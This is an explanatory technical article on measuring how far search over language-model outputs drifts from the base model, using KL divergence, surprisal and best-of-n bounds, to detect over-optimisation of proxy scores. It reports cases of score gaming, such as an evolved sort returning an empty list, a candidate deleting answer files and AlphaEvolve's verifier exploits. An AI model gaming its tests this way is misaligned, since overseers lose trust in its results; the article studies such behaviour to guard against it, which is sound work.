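# Measuring how far sequential search moves outputs from a base language model

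## Base models, search and misspecified goals

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to each possible next token and drawing one. Its first answer to a hard problem is often not the best it could give, so engineers have the model write many outputs, score each one automatically, and use the scores to search for something better. This kind of search has found new mathematical constructions. A well-known problem is that a score rarely captures everything people want, so a search that optimizes it heavily can return a useless output with a very high score.

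One way to watch for this is to measure drift, which is how far the search's outputs have moved from what the model would ordinarily write. The simplest search, best-of-n, draws n independent outputs and keeps the one that scores highest, and a formula bounds its drift using only n. Searches that use early scores to decide what to write next have no such general formula, and it is much less clear what to measure for them.

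### The probability of a whole text

The pieces are tokens: short words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the idea with the line "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not. A language model puts numbers on that intuition, and multiplying the numbers gives a probability for a whole text. For a text of T tokens:

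P(x₁ … x_T | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(x_T | prompt, x₁ … x_{T−1})

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that sorts a list of numbers, and the model gives `return` a probability of 0.8 as the first token of the function's body, then `sorted` 0.5, then `(x)` 0.9. If we ignore the end-of-text marker, the body `return sorted(x)` has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. Few texts are this probable. A program of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. People in the field therefore work with logarithms, which also turn the product into a sum.

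The base model is the language model before any search or selection. It gives every possible output a nonzero probability that depends on the prompt.

### Three searches for a sorting function

The sorting task could have ten tests, each with an input list and a check on what the function returns, and a function's score would be the share of tests it passes. Best-of-n generates n complete functions, tests them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores don't affect what the model writes, because the functions are already complete when they are tested. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation*, criticised best-of-n as inefficient because a single wrong token can ruin a program. Sequential search uses earlier scores to help decide what the model writes next.

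Beam search scores and selects unfinished outputs. In the version that *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested on school competition mathematics, the model writes N candidates for the first step of a solution and a scoring model rates each one. The search keeps the best N/M, and the model writes M continuations of each, which brings the count back to N. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept four candidates per round and generated up to twelve continuations of each, so at the widest setting the search discarded 44 of 48 candidates in every round.

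For the sorting function, a step might be one line of code. The steering happens through the culling: if a first line that opens a loop gets a low rating, no later line can build on that loop. Half a function can't run on the tests, so the rating has to be a prediction of how the finished function will do. (An older procedure with the same name keeps whichever beginnings the language model itself rates most probable, and uses no outside score at all.)

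Tree search can return to options that beam search would have discarded. Zhang and colleagues built a tree in which each node is the beginning of a program and each branch adds a token. In each round, the search selects a promising node and adds the model's most probable next tokens as children. The model then completes the program from that node, the completed program is run on the public tests, and the pass rate is used to update the value of every node on the path. The next round uses the updated values to select a node. On one illustrative problem (replace every character of a string with x), the program from sampling and filtering passed 22% of the tests, while the one from tree search passed them all.

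Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReMCTS*, put whole programs at the nodes. Their search picks the node with the highest value of a formula which, without its term for remembered errors, is roughly

average score + C × √( ln(parent's visits + 1) / (own visits + 1) ), with C = 1.4.

The first part favours programs that have led to good scores, and the second favours programs that the search has rarely visited. Suppose one draft of the sorting function averages 0.6 over five visits, another scored 0.4 on its only visit, and their parent has six visits. The formula gives about 1.40 for the first draft and 1.78 for the second, so the search develops the lower-scoring draft next. Scores also influence the search through the prompt, which gives the model the current program, the results of running it and notes on earlier mistakes before it writes a repair.

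Evolutionary search keeps a population of complete programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how this works in AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that they tried on 67 mathematical problems. The loop starts with a few simple programs. The system picks some of the better scorers, and the language model writes altered versions of them. An evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the model then alters the best of these. For the sorting task, a function that passes six tests would go into the prompt with its score, and the model would try to improve it.

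Most of these systems also try to keep the population varied. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) splits its population into "islands" that occasionally exchange their best programs, and keeps an archive with the best program of each kind, sorted by features such as complexity. A single agent runs each island in one long conversation, so it writes each new program with the earlier scores, or its own summary of them, in its context. However, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 121 runs of 100 rounds each, the final best program was typically only four to six edits from the starting one.

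Where scores enter the search affects how far outputs drift from the base model. Beam search can use them to choose among the base model's continuations of an unchanged prompt. In evolutionary search, scores also change the prompt, because the model writes the winning program in response to earlier high-scoring programs. That program may be quite probable given the late prompt but almost impossible given the original prompt, which defines the model's ordinary behaviour.

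### What the score leaves out

People who want a sorting function want it to sort any list, but a search might maximise how many of ten tests the function passes. That test score is a proxy score, the number that the search maximises as an imperfect substitute for what people want. The real aim seldom comes as a number, so experimenters choose a more trustworthy score, called the gold score, and treat it as the true one. Wang and colleagues, for instance, steered one version of their search with visible tests and judged the results on hidden ones.

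In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied written answers to instructions, scored by a reward model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They treated one large reward model as the gold standard and trained other models on its labels to serve as proxies. The gold score is itself only a stand-in. Human labellers sometimes prefer an answer that merely looks right, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture that error.

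The proxy–gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score, with both on a common scale. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored evolved contest programs on private tests and saw this in some of them.

Searches exploited loosely specified scores long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers, including one about a task almost the same as the sorting task. GenProg, an evolutionary repair system, tried to fix a buggy sorting program using tests that checked whether the output numbers were in order. The evolved "repair" always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured the distance between a program's output and the right answers, which were stored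 in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and all the other candidates then received perfect scores.

Search that uses language models can still exploit misspecified goals. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, for example when the verifier replaced a global condition such as positivity with a discrete approximation that left gaps. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) makes a manually designed "unhackable evaluator" the first step of its procedure, though such an evaluator is hard to build.

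These cases did little harm, and the GenProg researchers eventually got working programs by tightening the score or forbidding certain behaviour. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this pattern won't hold for far more capable systems. They model an agent that knows its environment and chooses the plan that scores best on a fixed proxy, which depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true aim. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a coding agent that manages an energy grid's software would need competence to do serious damage, because random actions are unlikely to produce a code change that anyone accepts.

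The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions that the agent is a perfect maximiser and that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal is much worse than ignorance. A beam search over a few dozen lines of Python is far from meeting these conditions. But Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable outcomes. Stopping a search at the right point requires some measure of how strongly it has optimised.

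Statistical relationships tend to collapse once people use them for control. The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways it happens.

- In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, so the top-scoring function was probably a bit lucky in its tests.
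- In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds, as with functions that return nothing and so never return numbers out of order.
- In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the proxy while breaking its connection to the goal, as when a program deletes the files that hold the right answers.
- In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with goals of its own games the proxy, as a programmer might who learned the ten tests and wrote code for those ten lists only.

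Regressional Goodhart is milder than the other kinds because, under simple assumptions, it slows the gold score's rise without reversing it. The assumptions are that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) extra points of gold score, or half a point if the variances are equal. A falling gold score therefore means that the noise has a different distribution or that another kind of Goodhart effect is at work. Gao and colleagues attribute the falls in their own experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart.

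Drift also matters for extremal Goodhart. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, "typical" outputs avoid this problem and "optimizing too hard" moves away from them. We can use a base model to define typical outputs as those it would write without search.

### Surprisal, KL divergence and perplexity

Suppose that the model's answers to the sorting task come in just three kinds. The numbers here are invented.

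| What the function does | Probability under base model | Probability under search | Density ratio | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls Python's built-in sort | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Runs a hand-written loop with a bug | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| Returns an empty list | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 | 4.61 |

The density ratio is the search's probability of producing an output divided by the base model's. For the empty-list trick the ratio is 30, so this search produces the trick 30 times as often as the base model does. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the base model's probability for an output. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An output with a base-model probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of −ln 0.01 = 4.61 nats, however it was produced.

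KL divergence describes the search as a whole. It is the average, over the search's own outputs, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.70) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.29) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.01) = −0.09 − 0.11 + 1.02 = 0.82 nats

It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the search and the base model assign the same probabilities. The entire positive part here comes from the empty list.

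KL divergence from the base model and average surprisal can move in opposite directions. The base model's own outputs have an average surprisal of 0.65 nats, and the search's outputs average 1.72. A different search that always returns the built-in sort has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.70) = 0.36 nats, so its outputs have drifted. But their average surprisal has dropped to 0.36 nats, because the built-in sort is the base model's most common output.

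Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. If the empty-list function is four tokens long, its perplexity is e^(4.61/4), or about 3.2, which is equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely options at each token. Adding 46 tokens of completely predictable comment lowers the perplexity to 1.10 but leaves the total surprisal unchanged. None of these definitions uses the score, so every number would be the same if the third row of the table held a high-scoring new algorithm of the same length and probability instead of an empty list.

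### Two jobs for a measure of drift

A measure of drift could be used to compare searches. If a beam search and an evolutionary search reach the same proxy score, an engineer may want to know which one moved outputs further from the base model. The measure could also serve as a warning that a bad outcome is close, so that someone stops the search or inspects its output before using it.

There are five candidate measures. The first is an estimate of the KL divergence itself. The second is the likelihood of the output under the base model, expressed as surprisal or perplexity. The third is the equivalent sample count, the n at which best-of-n would match the search in some stated respect. The fourth is the proxy–gold gap, which measures error in the score rather than distance from the base model. The fifth is novelty of strategy, which is whether the base model would have come up with what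 the output does or how it solves the task, regardless of wording.

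## Best-of-n sampling and its divergence formula

Best-of-n uses the scores only to compare finished outputs, so the output it returns depends only on their ranking. A short calculation with ranks gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model.

### Ranking the outputs by score

Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher. Suppose for now that no two outputs tie, and that each one is so improbable that the ranks form a continuous scale. A single draw from the base model is then equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. Best-of-n returns something at or below rank u only if all n draws land there, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the selected rank:

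n × u^(n−1)

The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u, because any of the n draws could be the one at u and the other n − 1 must all rank lower. The base model's density is 1 everywhere on this scale, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of the two densities. With n = 100, the ratio is 100 at the top (u = 1) and falls to 1 at about u = 0.955, so outputs in the top 4.5% become more common and all the others become rarer.

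Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence:

KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) × ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln u du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n over the selected ranks. The formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

For large n, the divergence is almost exactly one nat below ln n. A search that always drew from the top 1/n of outputs would have a divergence of exactly ln n. Best-of-n has a lower divergence because, about 37% of the time, none of its n draws is in the top 1/n.

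Best-of-n is a weak way to optimise because its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so doubling n adds at most 0.7 nats. In 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reported that reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to score well, typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per answer to reach 10 nats. It is still convenient for experiments because one batch of outputs is enough to estimate its results for every n up to the batch size.

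OpenAI presented the formula as exact for distributions with no point masses, where no single output has a positive probability. But every text that a language model can write has a positive probability, so the condition never strictly holds.

### An upper bound, not an equality

Since 2020, papers including Gao and colleagues' study of over-optimisation had used the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a score that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 1 unless all n draws are 0, so its probability of returning 1 is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Once that probability is close to 1, extra draws barely change the result. The divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula keeps growing with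 n.

Something similar can easily happen with code, because a set of ten tests has only eleven possible scores. If half of the base model's functions pass all ten tests, and best-of-n picks at random among tied functions, its divergence can't exceed ln 2 either.

The error comes from treating the ranks as continuous. A real output fills an interval of ranks from a to b, whose width is the output's probability under the base model. Best-of-n selects it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The integral above gives more weight to the top of the interval than to the bottom, but the whole interval is one output, so only the average density ratio across it matters. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's excess for each output is bⁿ − aⁿ times a KL divergence between two distributions on that interval. KL divergences are never negative, so the excesses can't cancel out.

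The three invented sorting functions from the previous section give an example with a rarer winner. Suppose the tests check only that the returned numbers are in order, and the score adds a bonus for speed. The empty-list function (base probability 0.01) then scores highest, followed by the built-in sort (0.70) and the buggy loop (0.29).

| n | Formula (nats) | True divergence, fair coin | True divergence, sorting functions |
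|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

The last column levels off at ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats, the surprisal of the empty-list function, because by then best-of-n returns almost nothing else.

The formula is close to the true divergence when the n draws are unlikely to include the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the two is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. If the base model gives no program a probability above 10⁻⁴⁶, which is plausible for some tasks that need 1,000 tokens, the gap at n = 60,000 is less than 10⁻³⁶ nats.

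The formula is loose when n times the base probability of the highest-scoring output is well above 1. The gap between the formula and the true divergence then grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of that product. The formula can be loose even at small n if the answer is predictable. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, it was loose at an n of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

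The true divergence can also rise in steps. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the highest-scoring of five possible outputs has a base probability of 10⁻⁴. The divergence levels off early, near ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats, because best-of-n keeps returning the second-best output. It climbs again only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear, and it ends up near 9.2 nats. The formula rises smoothly, so it would be a poor guide to when a search is about to find a rare exploit.

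Overestimating divergence errs on the side of caution when the formula is used as a warning, but it biases comparisons of search methods against best-of-n. Published curves that plot score against the formula's value therefore understate how well best-of-n does for a given divergence. More recently, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) correctly cites the formula as an upper bound.

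### Estimating the divergence from the selected outputs

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses one extra piece of information, the base model's probability for the output that best-of-n selected. With ε for that probability, the estimator is

d(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] / ε)

The estimate treats the selected output as the highest-scoring one, which therefore fills the top ε of the rank scale. Best-of-n would then select it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the last term is that output's exact contribution to the KL divergence. The first term applies the continuous formula to all the lower ranks. If nε is tiny, the estimate is close to ln n − (n − 1)/n. If nε is large, it is close to ln(1/ε), the surprisal of the selected output.

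For the sorting functions with n = 100, the estimator gives 3.59 nats when best-of-n returns the empty-list function and 0.36 when it returns the built-in sort. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 2.41 nats, close to the true value of 2.39. A single run would have been misleading because both estimates are far from the true value. Beirami and colleagues warn that the variance can be high when a rare, high-scoring output appears in some runs but not others.

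They prove that d(ε) is an upper bound on the divergence when ε is the base probability of the highest-scoring possible output. In practice, that output is usually unknown. They conjecture that the average of d(ε) is still an upper bound when ε is instead the base probability of the selected output. They haven't proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it.

Soft best-of-n is a randomised variant of best-of-n that is more likely to pick a sample the higher it scores. An earlier bound on its divergence from the base model used only n and the range of the score. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) points out that this bound can stay above the true divergence however large n gets. The paper replaces it with a bound that is at least as tight and also depends on how common high-scoring outputs are under the base model.

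### Other divergences

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived the same bound in a different way. The largest of n independent exponential random variables has a KL divergence of exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n from a single one. An order-preserving function can turn these variables into scores, and a further step can turn the scores into outputs. Neither step can increase the KL divergence, so the divergence of best-of-n outputs from the base model's outputs is at most the same value.

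This proof allows tied scores and infinitely many possible outputs, whereas Beirami and colleagues assume unique scores and finitely many outputs. The proof also works for other ways of comparing two distributions. The last column below is calculated from Mroueh's bounds.

| Divergence | What it measures | Upper bound for best-of-n | At n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Largest difference in the probability of any event | (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)) | 0.945 |
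| Chi-squared | Average of (density ratio − 1)² over base-model outputs | (n − 1)² / (2n − 1) | 49.3 |
| Forward KL | KL divergence with the base model and the search swapped | n − 1 − ln n | 94.4 nats |
| Rényi, order α | Like KL, but gives large density ratios more weight as α rises | ln(n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)) / (α − 1) | 3.92 nats for α = 2 |

Total variation can't exceed 1 and is already close to 1 at n = 100, so it barely distinguishes a strong search from a very strong one. Forward KL is very large because it averages over the base model's outputs, most of which are mediocre ones that best-of-100 hardly ever returns. As α rises, the Rényi bound approaches ln n, the logarithm of the largest density ratio that best-of-n can have.

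### A density ratio of at most n

This limit on the density ratio doesn't depend on picking the highest score. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove it for any rule that picks one of n independent draws. Let A be any set of outputs, such as all functions that return an empty list. Then

P(the rule returns something in A) = Σⱼ P(draw j is in A and the rule picks draw j) ≤ Σⱼ P(draw j is in A) = n × P(A under the base model)

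No rule for choosing among the n samples can make an output more than n times as probable as it is under the base model, whether the rule follows the score, ignores it, or is designed to pick the worst output. The KL divergence therefore can't exceed ln n. A later section discusses what this guarantees about bad outcomes.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) write the density ratio of best-of-n to the base model as a product of two factors. The first is the share of base outputs that score no higher than the given output, raised to the power n − 1, so it is at most 1. The second corrects for drawing the same output more than once and lies between 1 and n. The ratio gets close to its limit of n for outputs that are both rare and high-scoring. For the empty-list function with n = 100, it is 63.

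The limit applies equally to good and bad outcomes. If an excellent answer has a base probability of 1/C, all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/C)ⁿ. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) note in *Uniform Race* that no rule can return an output that is not among the draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, for an ideal method whose density ratio is C, any selection rule with fewer than C/2 draws performs worse than that method on some problems.

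### Why the derivation fails for sequential search

Looking at the candidates one after another isn't a problem in itself. Independent Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling algorithm, goes through independent draws in order and decides each time whether to keep its current output or switch to the new one. Shin and colleagues prove that it returns outputs with exactly the same probabilities as their own rule, which compares all n draws at once. The limit of n still holds. (Sampling until an output passes a threshold also uses independent draws, and has its own exact formula.)

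Problems arise when the scores influence what the model writes. Suppose an exploit takes ten lines of code, and the base model writes each line with probability 0.1, given the ones before it. The whole exploit then has probability 10⁻¹⁰, and best-of-4 can raise this to at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Now suppose a search samples four candidates for each line and keeps the highest-rated one, which is always the exploit's next line if it appears. Each line of the exploit is then chosen with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, and all ten are chosen with probability 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. Both searches generate forty lines of code, but the line-by-line search makes the exploit about 230,000 times as probable, compared with at most 4 times for best-of-4.

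Block and Polyanskiy's proof breaks because it needs each candidate to have the base model's probability of landing in A. In the line-by-line search, the model writes every line after the first as a continuation of lines that the search has already chosen. (For this particular scheme, Beirami and colleagues can still bound the KL divergence by adding up a term for each block of text.)

Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-n to a model that already produces best-of-n outputs is equivalent to best-of-n², and that M layers are equivalent to best-of-n^M. They use this in training by teaching the model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, then repeating the process from the improved model. If the imitation were perfect, ten rounds with n = 2 would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. Evolutionary search also reuses its best earlier outputs, but the same identity doesn't apply, because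 the effect of putting a good program in the prompt depends on the model and the task.

KL divergence depends on the total probability that the search returns a given output, which is a sum over every history that could have led to it. This probability is hard to work out, even with a complete record of a run. Best-of-n has a similar sum, over all possible outcomes of the other n − 1 draws, but ranking reduces it to the single factor u^(n−1).

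Sequential search has no such shortcut. In the beam search that discarded 44 of 48 candidates in each round, the same solution could have won against many other sets of candidates. In tree and evolutionary search, discarded candidates can also affect later outputs, through node values or notes in the prompt. The log of one run might show that the winning program had a probability of 0.5 given the final prompt, but we can't tell from this whether other runs would often reach the same program from different prompts or never produce it again.

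A deterministic search avoids the sum, but its KL divergence can be large even if the model always continues with its most probable tokens. If the tests also always give the same results, a tree search can return the same program on every run. Its KL divergence is then that program's surprisal, as it was for the search that always returned the built-in sort. For a program of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, this is 105 nats, compared with at most 10 for best-of-60,000.

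Most of those 105 nats may not come from optimisation. A model that writes its most probable token at every step, with no score or search, is also deterministic. If it wrote the same program, its divergence would be 105 nats too. With a fixed random seed, best-of-60,000 returns one program every time, so its divergence equals that program's surprisal, although the selection works the same way as without a fixed seed. An engineer therefore has to decide which parts of the procedure count as random before defining a divergence for sequential search.

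## The case for estimating KL divergence directly

Once an engineer has decided which parts of a search count as random, the search has some probability of returning each possible output. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) treats any such method as a map from the base model's distribution over outputs to a new one. The map could be best-of-n, a majority vote over sampled answers or a random walk through possible texts. KL divergence depends only on the two distributions, not on how the search got from one to the other, so a beam search and an evolutionary search can be measured on the same scale.

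It also adds up over steps. The log of an output's density ratio is a sum over its tokens, so the KL divergence of a whole search is a sum too. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use it in this form:

KL = average over the search's outputs of Σₜ KL( search's next-token probabilities ‖ base model's next-token probabilities )

where both sets of probabilities at position t are conditional on the tokens before it. If a search adds 0.1 nats at each of 50 tokens and 3 nats at one other, the total is 8 nats, and the engineer knows which token to look at first. Total variation doesn't add up like this.

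The third argument is that developers already use KL divergence as a budget. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and Beirami and colleagues describe many of its methods as attempts to maximise

average score − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

β is the number of points subtracted from the score for each nat of KL divergence. The best distribution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a flawed test gives the built-in sort 0.8, the buggy loop 0.4 and the empty-list function 1.0, with β = 0.1. The base probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 become about 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. The average score rises from 0.69 to 0.82 with a KL divergence of 0.41 nats, and no other distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher average score. Any search's average score can therefore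 be compared with the highest possible at the same KL divergence.

The objective is used for search as well as training. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) builds a beam search on it. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) calls the objective a common starting point but notes that recent work has challenged the use of KL divergence as the penalty.

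KL divergence is difficult to calculate in practice because its definition uses the search's own probability for each output, which a search rarely provides. The difficulty varies with the kind of search.

### Blockwise search

The easiest sequential search to analyse generates n candidates for the next block of B tokens, keeps the highest-rated one, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues call this a simple form of tree search and beam search. They prove that its KL divergence from the base model is at most the average number of blocks times the best-of-n bound, K(n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

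To see why, split an output into blocks b₁, b₂, and so on. With Q for the search and P for the base model, its density ratio is

Q(b₁ b₂ …) / P(b₁ b₂ …) = Q(b₁)/P(b₁) × Q(b₂ | b₁)/P(b₂ | b₁) × …

The search throws away its rejected blocks, so its next step depends only on the text it has kept. Given that text, the n candidates are independent draws from the base model, and the search keeps the best. Each step is therefore ordinary best-of-n applied to a block. The best-of-n bound holds for any base distribution, so the logarithm of each factor averages at most K(n), whatever the earlier blocks were. An output that has already ended contributes nothing. Adding up the steps gives

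KL ≤ Σᵢ P(the search writes an i-th block) × K(n) = (average number of blocks) × K(n)

The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the ratings. A terrible rating model gets the same bound as a perfect one.

With 16 candidates per block, K(16) = 2.773 − 0.9375 = 1.835 nats. A 256-token output has eight 32-token blocks, so the bound is 8 × 1.835 = 14.7 nats. For a single output, the density ratio can be as high as 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion. The table compares this setup with other ways to use the same 4,096 tokens.

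| Search for a 256-token output | Largest possible density ratio | Upper bound on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 complete outputs | 16 | 1.8 |
| 16 candidates per 32-token block, keep 1 | 16⁸ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ | 14.7 |
| 16 candidates per 32-token block, keep 4 | 16 × 4⁷ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁵ | 12.5 |
| 16 candidates per token, keep 1 | 16²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 470 |

The theorem covers only searches that keep one block, so it doesn't apply to the third row, but a counting argument bounds the KL divergence there. In the first round, the expected number of copies of a particular block among the 16 candidates is 16 times its base probability. Culling can't raise that number. Each surviving copy then gets four continuations, so the expected number of copies of a particular two-block text is at most 16 × 4 times its base probability. After eight rounds the factor is 16 × 4⁷, and the KL divergence can't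 exceed the logarithm of this, 12.5 nats. The beam search in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) varies its width from block to block. The same argument applies to it, with a different factor for each block, as long as the base model writes the continuations.

How close these bounds are to the true value depends on how predictable the blocks are. Suppose the model always gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest thinly over the other tokens. Two independent 32-token blocks are then identical about 0.12% of the time. If different blocks never tie on rating, Beirami and colleagues' limit on the error of the best-of-n formula puts each block's contribution within 0.57 nats of 1.835. The true total for the second row then lies between about 10.2 and 14.7 nats, which is precise enough to be useful.

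With one-token blocks, the bound can be far too high. If the highest-rated token is always the base model's most likely token, with a probability of 0.9, the search returns practically the same text every time. Its true divergence over 256 tokens is 256 × ln(1/0.9) = 27 nats, but the bound is 470. An engineer can get a closer estimate by applying the best-of-n estimator from the previous section to each block, using the base model's probability for the winning block. For a winning token with a probability of 0.9, the estimator gives 0.105 nats, while the bound gives 1.835.

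Block length also affects how many samples the search needs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) studies texts made of independent symbols, where a text's score is the average of its symbols' scores. It shows that choosing among whole texts needs exponentially more samples as the texts get longer, while choosing symbol by symbol doesn't.

For example, suppose a text has 100 symbols, each good with probability 0.5. A text with at least 75 good symbols turns up about once in 3.5 million draws. If the search instead draws two candidates for every symbol and keeps the better one, each symbol is good with probability 0.75, and 200 symbol draws produce about 75 good ones. However, the search must call the scoring model at every symbol, which can be impractical if each call takes a lot of compute.

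The two routes have similar KL divergences, 13.1 nats for the symbol-by-symbol search and at most about 14 for best-of-3.5-million, despite the huge difference in computation. In this model, the best achievable trade-off between score and KL divergence is the same at either level. This counts in favour of KL divergence as a measure of drift, since it depends on where the outputs end up and not on how much computation it took to get them there. Verdun and colleagues acknowledge that real language is nothing like independent symbols and that real scores almost certainly don't add up in this way. In real text, a search that chooses early can miss the best ending because the beginning that leads to it may look bad.

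### Noise in estimates from samples

When the search's probabilities are available, the obvious way to estimate KL divergence is to run the search many times and average the log density ratios. This naive Monte Carlo estimate is right on average but noisy. In the first section's table, only the empty list has a positive log ratio, and the search returns it 30% of the time. The other 70% of single runs give a negative estimate, even though KL divergence can't be negative. With five runs, there is still a 17% chance that none returns the empty list, which makes the estimate negative. It would take about 290 runs to reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 nats.

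Amini and colleagues reduce the noise with Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique. At each position, the naive method uses the log ratio of the token the search drew. Their estimator instead averages the log ratio over every token the search could have drawn there, weighting each by its probability. Each of these averages is a KL divergence, so the total is never negative. This adds little computation because a language model computes all the next-token probabilities anyway.

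They tested this by comparing GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a version trained further to write positive film reviews. The average divergence across 512 prompts was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the naive estimator and 0.11 for theirs, roughly the same improvement as doubling the number of samples.

A popular alternative adds the term (original probability / new probability − 1), which averages zero in theory and guarantees a non-negative estimate. In the same test, this estimator averaged 6.28 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The problem came from reviews that were likely under the original model but that the new model almost never generated, because they make the ratio very large.

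Estimating KL divergence directly usually requires next-token probabilities from both the base model and whatever is being compared with it. A second trained model can supply them, but a search usually can't. For a search that draws complete outputs until one passes a threshold, however, the number of draws, M, is enough. Beirami and colleagues prove that 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. If the search accepts the 100th draw, the estimate is 5.2 nats.

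### Tree search as a penalised optimisation

Some tree searches do supply next-token probabilities, through their visit counts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, chooses which move to explore next by taking the highest value of

average value + c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + own visits)

The prior is the probability that a neural network gives to the move before any search. For text, it would be the base model's next-token probability. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, prove that under this rule the shares of visits track the distribution that maximises

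average value − λ × KL(prior ‖ search)

Each new visit goes to the option where it would raise this objective fastest. If the best distribution stays fixed during the search, then after 50 visits to three options, each option's share of the visits is within 0.04 of its probability under that distribution.

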